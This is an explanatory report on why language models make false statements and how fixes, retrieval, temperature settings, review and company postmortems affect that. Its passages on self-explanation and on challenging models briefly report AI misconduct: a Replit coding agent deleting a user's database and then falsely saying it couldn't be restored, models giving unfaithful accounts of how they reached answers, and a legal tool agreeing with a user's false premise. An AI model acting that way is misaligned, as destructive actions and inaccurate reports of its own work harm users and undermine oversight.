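Penalties help only if a model has low confidence in its doubtful answers. If the shop's chatbot is 70% confident in "30 days" because most shops have that rule, it will still give the wrong answer under a 50% threshold. The shop could set a higher threshold and send more questions to an employee, but a chatbot that has just read last year's policy page may be almost certain of the outdated rule.

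### When a model recognizes a name

Researchers have also studied the internal mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers identified and altered patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declined to answer by default, because a group of internal features, active for almost any question, caused it to say that it had too little information. When the question concerned something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features representing a "known entity" suppressed that default, and the model answered.

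The researchers then asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it declined to answer. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, it fairly consistently replied that Batkin played chess. Changing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence than reading the model's answers alone.

The same suppression can happen by mistake. A model may recognize a name but have little other information about the person, and recognizing the name can be enough to make it give a plausible answer instead of declining. In one case, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he hadn't written, yet it declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher.

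A model may decline to answer about a completely unknown name but invent something about a half-familiar one. Users who believe that models fail on obscure subjects may therefore check the wrong answers. Given this pattern, a lawyer might take particular care with citations attributed to well-known judges, although looking up every citation would be safer.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only part of what happens inside the model, even for short prompts. Other models may also work differently. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, before the model had written anything, they compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start a phrase such as "I don't know". This comparison matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

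The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Yet they did distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models often fail to act on information they already have.

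They trace this to a small set of components. Some in the earlier layers push the model towards answering, and others in later layers push against it, often too weakly. In Anthropic's account, by contrast, the model's default is to decline. The teams used different models and methods, so both accounts may be right.

Strengthening the components that favor declining to answer barely reduced unsupported answers, even when the researchers multiplied the components' effect by 1,000. Training a small classifier on the components' activity worked better, improving decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 percentage points. However, the classifier requires access to the model's internal activity, which a business that rents a model from an AI company usually doesn't have.

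### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures what models know and how often they guess, using questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. In October 2026, the firm reported a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

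These figures don't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were false. The rate leaves out every question the model got right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. It would give wrong answers to about 24 of the remaining 40 and decline or partly answer the other 16. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

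A model can therefore answer more questions correctly and still have a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

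On 100 questions, Claude would give about 9 more right answers than Gemini, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini would be the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A team that wants ideas to check might prefer Claude, while a shop that has to honor whatever its chatbot promises would probably prefer Gemini.

The models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored barely above 0. The best score in October 2026 was 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. The test covers general knowledge, so its scores can't predict how a model will handle a shop's own pages. They do suggest that the choice of model affects what happens when a search finds nothing useful.

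### Legal research tools that use retrieval

If models made false statements only because they lacked information, a product that searched a good library before answering would make very few. Some legal technology companies had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a law journal article, tested this by putting more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval.

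"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer to a legal question as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4, tested without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Among the legal products that use retrieval, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on about 17% each. Retrieval probably helped, but the products may also have differed in their models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

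A tool with a low hallucination rate wasn't always useful. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete answers or refusals.

The tools made several kinds of errors. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had already overturned. Westlaw's tool made up a statement and attributed it to the federal bankruptcy rules. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false claim that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, when she had joined it. A lawyer could catch the overturned standard by checking whether a later case had changed the law, the made-up statement by reading the rule, and the false claim about Ginsburg by questioning the premise of the request.

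Magesh and colleagues identified four contributing causes of errors: poor retrieval, sources that didn't apply to the question, agreement with a user's mistake, and faulty reasoning. More documents might help with poor retrieval, but not with agreement with a user's mistake or faulty reasoning. The researchers couldn't see inside the products they tested, so they inferred these causes from the answers and couldn't confirm them by changing one component at a time.

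The test questions were also deliberately difficult, some with false premises, so lawyers asking routine questions may see fewer errors. The tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since, but the New Jersey public defenders still reported false citations from a retrieval-based application in 2026. Legal research tools also appear in that year's court records of cases about AI errors.

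### When a document makes a model answer

Retrieval can also cause errors. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren and colleagues sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers 10.2% of the time when it had no documents, and 66.1% of the time when it had documents that didn't contain enough information. The related but inadequate text seems to have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

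The shop's chatbot could make this mistake if it had a page about returning shoes and a customer asked about the deadline for coats. It might give the deadline for shoes, even though, without the page, it might have said that it didn't know.

Whether retrieval reduces wrong answers then depends on how often the search finds enough information. Suppose that a model behaves like Gemma, and that it gives wrong answers 5% of the time when the documents are sufficient. If the search succeeds for a share q of the questions, the overall percentage of wrong answers is

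5q + 66.1(1 − q)

This rate falls below the 10.2% measured without documents only when the search succeeds for more than about 91% of questions. The 5% is invented, and the two measured figures may come from different mixes of questions, so the result is only an illustration. A shop might accept some extra errors if retrieval produced many more right answers.

Blocking every answer that rests on insufficient documents would be too strict. Joren and colleagues found that models often answered correctly anyway, because they could use what they had learned in training. The researchers therefore considered both whether the documents were sufficient and how confident the model was when deciding whether the model should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2% to 10%.

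More recent research supports the finding that models often answer from inadequate documents. Nguyen and colleagues used three question sets in 2026, two of which give the model text. One provides passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, and the other leaves out a document the answer depends on. This isn't a direct replication, because the 27% average covers all three sets and the researchers didn't compare each question with and without its documents. Ahmed and colleagues made that comparison, but for outdated pages.

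Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. A developer who adds retrieval without testing whether the product can decline to answer has addressed only one of the two causes of false statements.

### Where retrieval breaks down

A shop's chatbot could go wrong at any point between the shop's records and the customer, and a better model would fix only some of these failures.

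| Where it fails | What the customer might get | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written the rule down | A common rule from other shops | Write the rule down |
| The shop's records contradict each other | Either rule, depending on the search | Decide which record is correct |
| The search finds an old version | Last year's deadline | Remove old pages or state when they stopped applying |
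| The search finds a related page | The deadline for shoes | Improve the search and let the chatbot decline |
| The software drops the right page before the model receives it | Half an answer | Change how the software ranks or cuts results |
| The model misreads the right page | The exchange period instead of the refund period | Use a better model, or have someone check |
| The linked page doesn't support the answer | A false answer that looks well sourced | Open the link and find the sentence |

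The last failure can make an error harder to notice, because many users take a link as proof. But the link also gives careful users somewhere to start, so retrieval can make an answer faster to check even when it's wrong.

### Where retrieval helps

Retrieval suits facts that a model had little chance of learning, such as a small shop's rules, a customer's order, or anything that changed after training. These facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out through better reasoning. Supplying the right information helped with both the genomics questions Lin describes and the fictional bank's support tasks.

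The bank result also suggests how the shop's manager could estimate the value of a better search before paying for one. She could collect 50 questions the chatbot got wrong, paste the current rule into the input for each, and run each several times. If the chatbot then answers 40 correctly, a perfect search could correct at most about 80% of these errors. If it answers only 15 correctly, a better search alone would leave most of them uncorrected. The test would show whether getting the right text to the model is enough, though not why the original answers were wrong.

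She should include some questions that the chatbot already answers correctly, to check whether the extra text introduces new errors, and some whose answers aren't on any page, to check whether the chatbot still declines to answer them.

### Omissions in clinical notes

A model can also make mistakes when it has the whole source. In the 2025 paper *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues gave a model transcripts of medical consultations and had it write a clinical note for each one. Clinicians then compared the notes with the transcripts.

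They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The two rates have different denominators. The first is a share of the sentences in the notes, because an invented statement appears there. The second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, because that is where the missing information was. Transcripts are much longer than notes, so the difference in the number of errors was far greater than the rates suggest:

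| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

Major errors were those that could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors.

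Even a perfect filter for invented statements would therefore catch only about 10% of the errors the clinicians found and 23% of the major ones. It would leave 286 major errors, even though a hospital using it could truthfully report that it had eliminated hallucinations.

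## Tests of common fixes

Better documents and filters cost money, so the clothing shop's manager may first try something cheaper. She could add a sentence to the chatbot's system prompt, lower its temperature, ask it whether it is sure, or print a warning under its answers. She could also have an employee read the answers before they go out.

### Instructions and personas

Telling a model "do not hallucinate" can help only if the model was able to avoid the error. Threatening it or offering it a tip assumes that errors come from a lack of effort. Telling the model it is an expert assumes that it has the knowledge and only needs the right role to use it.

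Small changes of tone affect answers, but not in a consistent direction. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. On some questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer". The polite wording did better on some questions and the command on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

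Suppose the manager adds "please" to the question about coats and the chatbot gets it right. She may conclude that politeness works and use it everywhere, although it could make other answers worse. She would have to try both wordings many times on a range of questions to find out. This experiment can't show what threats or tips do, since an order is milder than a threat, but testing those on a single question could mislead her too.

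Asking a model to "think step by step" is better supported, since working in steps helped models count letters. The same team's *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) found that the request slightly improved average performance in models that don't reason before answering, but occasionally made them miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Models designed to reason took longer and gained little or no accuracy.

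Expert personas can lower accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six open models. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. With a mathematical persona, it gave the number of outcomes below 3 as nine, when there is only one.

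Personas improved tone and format, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. In two models trained to reason, almost any persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its expertise. Hu and colleagues think these gains came from the longer prompt rather than the expert role.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on personas as mixed. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that models react to irrelevant details in a persona and warns that an expert role may lead users to overestimate a model's reliability. A shop that introduces its chatbot as a "returns expert" might therefore gain customers' trust without giving them better answers.

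### Warning the model about a particular mistake

Instructions have worked better when they warn the model about a particular kind of error. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. A cautionary prompt lowered the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

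Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes the caution as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. It quotes a researcher as saying the line cut errors "nearly in half", but the average error rate fell by a third.

*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) tested a prompt that warned three models about misleading text inside images. With the prompt, errors caused by this text fell by 52% to 91%, depending on the model and the difficulty of the images.

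In both tests, the model could have detected the trap from its input and training. The shop's manager can't count on the same result, because the chatbot's input may not show that the rule on last year's page has changed. She should also check whether a caution makes the chatbot less likely to use correct pages.

How a user frames a request can also matter. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that they should have refused. Their hallucination rate differed by 21 percentage points (uncertainty range 8 to 34) between requests framed as documentation and those framed as questions. Instructions can also include a check. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) cites a comparison of five prompting strategies for industrial use, in which procedures with explicit verification steps produced more consistent and better-supported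 answers.

### Temperature zero and accuracy

People set the temperature to zero to make a model's answers true or to make them repeatable, and each effect needs its own test. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* gives the reasoning for expecting true answers, which is that choosing less likely words raises the risk of an implausible answer. But a low temperature may lead a model to overlook rare diagnoses, and it can't help when the most likely answer is wrong.

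Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference in the test by Omar and colleagues. Roig ran a much larger experiment for the company Kamiwaza AI, reported in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig generated documents from a database of known facts and questioned 35 open models about them. Some questions were about things that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The table shows how often each setting did best across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

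| Measure | Zero was best | One of the three higher settings was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 | 48 |

A temperature of zero is a reasonable first choice for someone who can't test every setting. It came out best for fabrication in 42 of Roig's 90 combinations, while the three higher settings averaged 16 each. If temperature made no difference, each setting would come out best in about 22. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, but this compares zero with the three higher settings combined.

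The choice of temperature matters little for accuracy. With the shortest documents, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points. With long documents, some models fell into endless repetition up to 48 times as often at a temperature of zero as at 1.0.

### Temperature zero and repeatability

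A model may give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should never change. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with a small Llama model. At 0.7, almost every run produced a different output. These figures count differences in wording, so two distinct outputs may mean the same thing.

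Engineers usually blamed the way graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first calculation, 0.1 is too small compared with the large number to affect the result. A GPU performs many calculations at once, and engineers assumed they finished in a different order each time.

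In September 2025, Horace He gave a different explanation on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The calculations that produce a model's answer usually don't depend on which part of the processor finishes first. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic. A different batch size can change how the server groups and orders its additions, which slightly changes the probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

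Horace He's team tested whether batch size was causing identical requests to get different answers. With the usual calculations, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built the same approach into its software for running models.

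The older explanation, that GPUs were to blame, could have led engineers to the wrong safeguard, such as moving the model to a different kind of processor. Other processors have the same problem with batches, according to a passage from He's post that Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog. A month after the correction, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) still gave GPU concurrency as an example of the cause.

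Answers can vary between runs without varying in quality. In the same paper, GPT-5, whose temperature users can't set, had a success rate that stayed close to 96% across three runs on one task. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy shifted by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

A business that rents a model usually can't change how the provider batches requests. If it runs its own model, it can make the answers repeatable. Repeatable answers can still be false, but they make errors easier to diagnose, because any difference after a change must come from that change.

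### Asking the model why it failed

A user who asks a model to explain an error assumes that it can observe its own workings. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

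The same could happen if the manager asked her chatbot why it had said "30 days". It might reply that it had misread the policy, because that is a common explanation, even if the software had never given it the current policy. Models can also be wrong about what they can do. For example, a coding agent from the company Replit wrongly told a user that he couldn't restore a database it had deleted.

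The explanation may still suggest something to check. If the chatbot's explanation gives an old page as the cause, the manager can look at the record of what the chatbot retrieved. She shouldn't delete the page or rewrite the prompt based on the explanation alone.

### Asking the model whether it is sure

Some of the engineering students surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil asked a model how confident it was. If a chatbot reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, the figure is accurate overall but doesn't help users decide which answers to check. A manager could take 200 answers she has already checked, ask for the chatbot's confidence in each, and see whether the wrong answers tend to have lower confidence.

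Challenging an AI system's answer can make it worse. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, researchers asked four AI systems 237 exam questions and challenged their answers in three rounds. About a third of the answers changed in the first round. The starting figures below are calculated from the other three columns.

| System | Right at first | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Right at the end |
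|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 | 10 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 | 17 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 | 18 | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 | 25 | 140 |

All four systems ended with fewer right answers. When challenged, Gemini corrected 31% of its wrong answers (10 of 32) and changed 21% of its right answers (43 of 205) to wrong ones. Its score fell because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. At these rates, challenging Gemini would raise its score only if it started with fewer than about 60% right.

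Whether a model changes its answer when challenged gives some indication of whether the first answer was right. Gemini kept 162 answers after the first challenge, and 92% of those were right, compared with about 86% of all its first answers. A changed answer might therefore be a reason to look the matter up, but not a reason to simply accept the new answer. These models date from around early 2025, and newer ones may change their answers less easily. The challenges may also have been more forceful than a neutral "Are you sure?"

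Asking the question again in a new chat, as some of the students did, avoids that pressure but misses any error the model repeats.

### Warning labels

A warning under each answer is meant to make readers more careful. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 419 people in the US. GPT-3.5 wrote true answers to general questions, then a subtly false version and an obviously false version of each. In one example, white in the true answer became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one.

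Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. About half saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows how often people rated a false answer as inaccurate.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly false answers | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false answers | 48% | 57% |

The warning helped a little and didn't make people significantly more doubtful of true answers, but people who saw it still missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. It also had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared false answers. Nahar and colleagues describe detection as near or below chance, which they put at 40% because two of the five ratings counted as correct. That comparison is rather harsh, since choosing "unsure" counted as missing the error.

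The effect could be smaller in everyday use. The researchers asked everyone to judge accuracy, so even the group without a warning had a reason to be suspicious. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and participants saw the warning for only about 15 minutes. A customer who sees the same warning under hundreds of mostly correct answers may stop reading it.

Medical disclaimers in AI answers declined significantly between 2022 and 2025, according to research led by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford and reported in AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. Daneshjou and colleagues worry that patients will overestimate the answers' authority. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that bringing the disclaimers back would help only modestly.

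### Human review

A reviewer who knows the right answer can stop a wrong one whatever caused it. But people can miss many errors when they judge plausible answers without training, as the warning experiment showed. Its participants recognized 72% of the true answers as accurate. If an employee did no better than the participants who saw the warning, and the shop's 50 weekly errors were as subtle as "pale violet", she would catch about 16 of them and would doubt or reject about 263 of the 950 correct answers.

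A check that catches only 32% of errors would barely beat adding documents, which removed 28% in the earlier comparison, and it would take far more staff time. The shop's employee should catch a larger share of errors about return deadlines if she has the current rule in front of her. Her advantage would shrink on questions that the shop has no written rule for.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each independently catches 32% of errors, together they catch about 54% (1 − 0.68 × 0.68). The second reviewer adds much less if both find the same errors hard to spot.

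Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not help either. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared teams that assessed whether published social science research was reproducible. Teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it. These teams were checking research, not a chatbot's answers, so the result is only indirect evidence.

Instructions also limit what reviewers find. Suppose reviewers are told to look for hallucinations in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined. If they catch half of the 84 major hallucinations and notice no omissions, they will find 42 of the 370 major errors, or 11%. Even doctors with a broader task can miss omissions. In one case, only one of three annotators noticed that a gastric bypass was missing.

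### Which errors each fix can reach

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides hallucinations into those that come from the prompt and those that come from the model, and argues that developers need to know which they have. This helps with choosing between a new prompt and a new model, but it leaves little room for a software bug or a missing document. The five fixes differ in how much they depend on the cause:

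| Fix | Type | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Cause-specific | Those the model can avoid with the information it has | A rule the model never received |
| Temperature zero | Cause-specific | Those that come from choosing a less likely token | A wrong answer that is also the most likely one |
| Asking the model | Mostly cause-specific | Guesses that change between attempts | Errors the model repeats |
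| Warning label | Cause-neutral | Any that the reader then doubts and checks | Plausible falsehoods |
| Human review | Cause-neutral | Any that the reviewer can recognize | Those she isn't looking for |

A fix that doesn't depend on the cause of an error can still be weak. In the experiment, the warning led people to spot about 6 or 7 more of every 100 subtle falsehoods. Removing old pages addresses only one cause, but if those pages cause 30% of the shop chatbot's errors and removing them prevents 90% of those, it eliminates 27 of every 100 errors.

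Combined fixes can also miss errors. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that gives the model every number it needs for a summary, tells it to add nothing, and sets the temperature to 0.2 for consistency. A filter then rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace to the input. According to the paper, this limits fabrication but not misinterpretation. A summary could give a patient's real heart rate, wrongly call it normal, and still pass the filter.

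The manager can measure how well her reviewer catches errors by planting some. She could add 20 wrong answers to the reviewer's weekly queue, ten with an outdated deadline and ten missing an important condition, and remove any the reviewer misses before they reach a customer. If the reviewer catches nine of the wrong deadlines but only two of the omissions, the manager will know that the reviewer needs a list of what each answer must include.

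## Postmortems of deployed systems

After a real failure, an organization has to work out the cause from whatever records it kept, unlike the manager who plants an error in her reviewer's queue and already knows its cause. Some organizations then publish a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what they changed. Their engineers can read logs, settings and code that courts and the people who maintain incident databases rarely see. But the organization chooses what to publish, and it may have reasons to prefer one cause to another.

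### Whether the AI made it up

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to everyone who used its search engine in the US. Users soon shared absurd ones, including advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue. The first explanation was hallucination, as in the Gizmodo headline *Google Search Is Now a Giant Hallucination*.

Google rejected this in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, which explains that the feature bases its summaries on web pages and so generally doesn't "make things up". The company blamed misread questions, misread pages and a shortage of good information. Its main example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had asked before. Few serious pages discuss it, but a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to that page. Other bad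 advice, such as the glue, came from discussion forums.

If Google's explanation is right, even a model that never invented anything would have repeated the joke. Google therefore limited the use of satire and forum posts as sources for its overviews and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. It also stopped showing overviews for some questions where they had been less helpful. Removing an overview prevents errors whatever their cause, but users also lose any good answers it would have given.

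Outsiders could check the part about the satirical page, but they have to rely on Google's account for much of the rest. Google found the causes by looking for patterns in the errors, and its post doesn't break the errors down by cause. Google reports that overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. This figure covers harmful or obscene content, so a false but harmless answer wouldn't count.

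The dispute is also partly about what counts as a hallucination, because an overview that repeats satire agrees with its source but is false. Search Engine Land reported Google's account under the words "No hallucinations", dropping Google's qualifier "generally". Straight Arrow's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a later argument over a statistic. A Google executive replied that it wasn't technically a hallucination because Google's model "is grounded in the web", and added that several websites repeat the figure. The websites are evidence about this particular answer, but grounding only describes how the product works, and legal research tools that work in a similar way have still made up statements.

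The cause of the Air Canada chatbot's error remains unknown. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. Rivers (2024), deciding *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

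The ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot made up the refund policy, although the headline of *AI Gone Wild*, an article by the law firm Manatt, says "Chatbot Fabricated". Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place on 11 November, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have used replies written by an employee, who could have misunderstood the rule or copied an old version of it. If a language model wrote the reply, it could have invented the rule or misread the correct page. Correcting a script would fix an employee's error but not a language model's.

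Rivers didn't have to choose between these causes, because the legal question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care. He held that a company is responsible for false information on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page provides it. Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools.

Air Canada blamed Moffatt for not following the proper procedure and argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An airline employee had told Moffatt in February 2023 that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the ruling doesn't record what the airline changed.

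### When users say a model has got worse

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality when demand was high. At first, the complaints looked like normal variation, which would have required no fix.

Both explanations were wrong, according to Anthropic. On 9 September, its public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), reported two bugs and denied that the company ever intentionally degrades its models. Eight days later, Anthropic published a postmortem that described three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes them:

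| Bug | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| The software sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window | Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong server setting corrupted the generation of tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the processors, disrupted the search for the most likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

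Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

Deliberate throttling would probably have lowered quality at busy times and across many models, whereas the three bugs affected particular models on particular dates. A customer who had kept dated examples could check whether those examples matched the bugs. Finding the bugs doesn't rule out throttling as well, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's denial for that. A user who believed in throttling might have saved difficult work for quiet hours, which wouldn't have avoided these bugs.

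Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, more places to run them, and better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy. On the forum Hacker News, Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. A unit test could stop the compiler bug from returning. Broader quality tests might catch a bug nobody has thought of, but they can miss small declines.

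In the spring of 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those who suspected a deliberate change were partly right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, made for three different reasons, and none in the model itself:

| Change | Reason for it | What users noticed | How Anthropic traced it |
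|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 March to 7 April, the model put less effort into reasoning by default | Long waits for answers | Claude seemed less intelligent | User feedback |
| From 26 March, the software deleted old reasoning when a user returned after an hour; until 10 April, a bug repeated the deletion on every turn | Faster, cheaper returns to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | More than a week of debugging |
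| From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told the model to be brief | A new model was wordy | Worse code | Removing lines from the prompt and testing again |

Anthropic's evidence is most direct for the third cause, a new instruction in the prompt, because engineers changed the prompt and measured the result. Weeks of testing before release had shown no problem. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the new instruction had lowered performance by 3%.

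The best response depended on which change had affected the user. Raising the effort setting would have undone the first change. Starting a new session would probably have stopped the repeated deletions, although the user might have attributed the improvement to a shorter conversation rather than to the end of a bug. Neither step would have removed the instruction to be brief. A user who tried both in mid-April without success could easily have concluded that the model itself had got worse. Willison (2026) accepts that the complaints were real but doesn't blame the models.

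Finding the change that caused an error doesn't establish why a company made it. Anthropic said it deleted old reasoning to shorten waits. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that the real aim was to save money. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that returning to a very long conversation could use up a large part of a customer's allowance. Anthropic may have had more than one of these motives, and the bug would have had the same effect under any of them.

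InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who reported that the prompt still contained the instruction to be brief after Anthropic said the instruction had been removed. The user wrote a script to counter five supposed failings of the model, including a tendency not to reread its sources. The output improved, which InfoQ treats as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script addressed several suspected causes at once, so the improvement can't show that the instruction caused the problem.

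Another user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her audit supported the complaints with measurements that didn't depend on Anthropic. It couldn't show which of the company's changes was responsible, because finding that out required access to the product's code and settings.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to release risky changes gradually. A gradual release limits the damage from a bad change if someone notices the problem before the change reaches everyone.

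### A combination of changes

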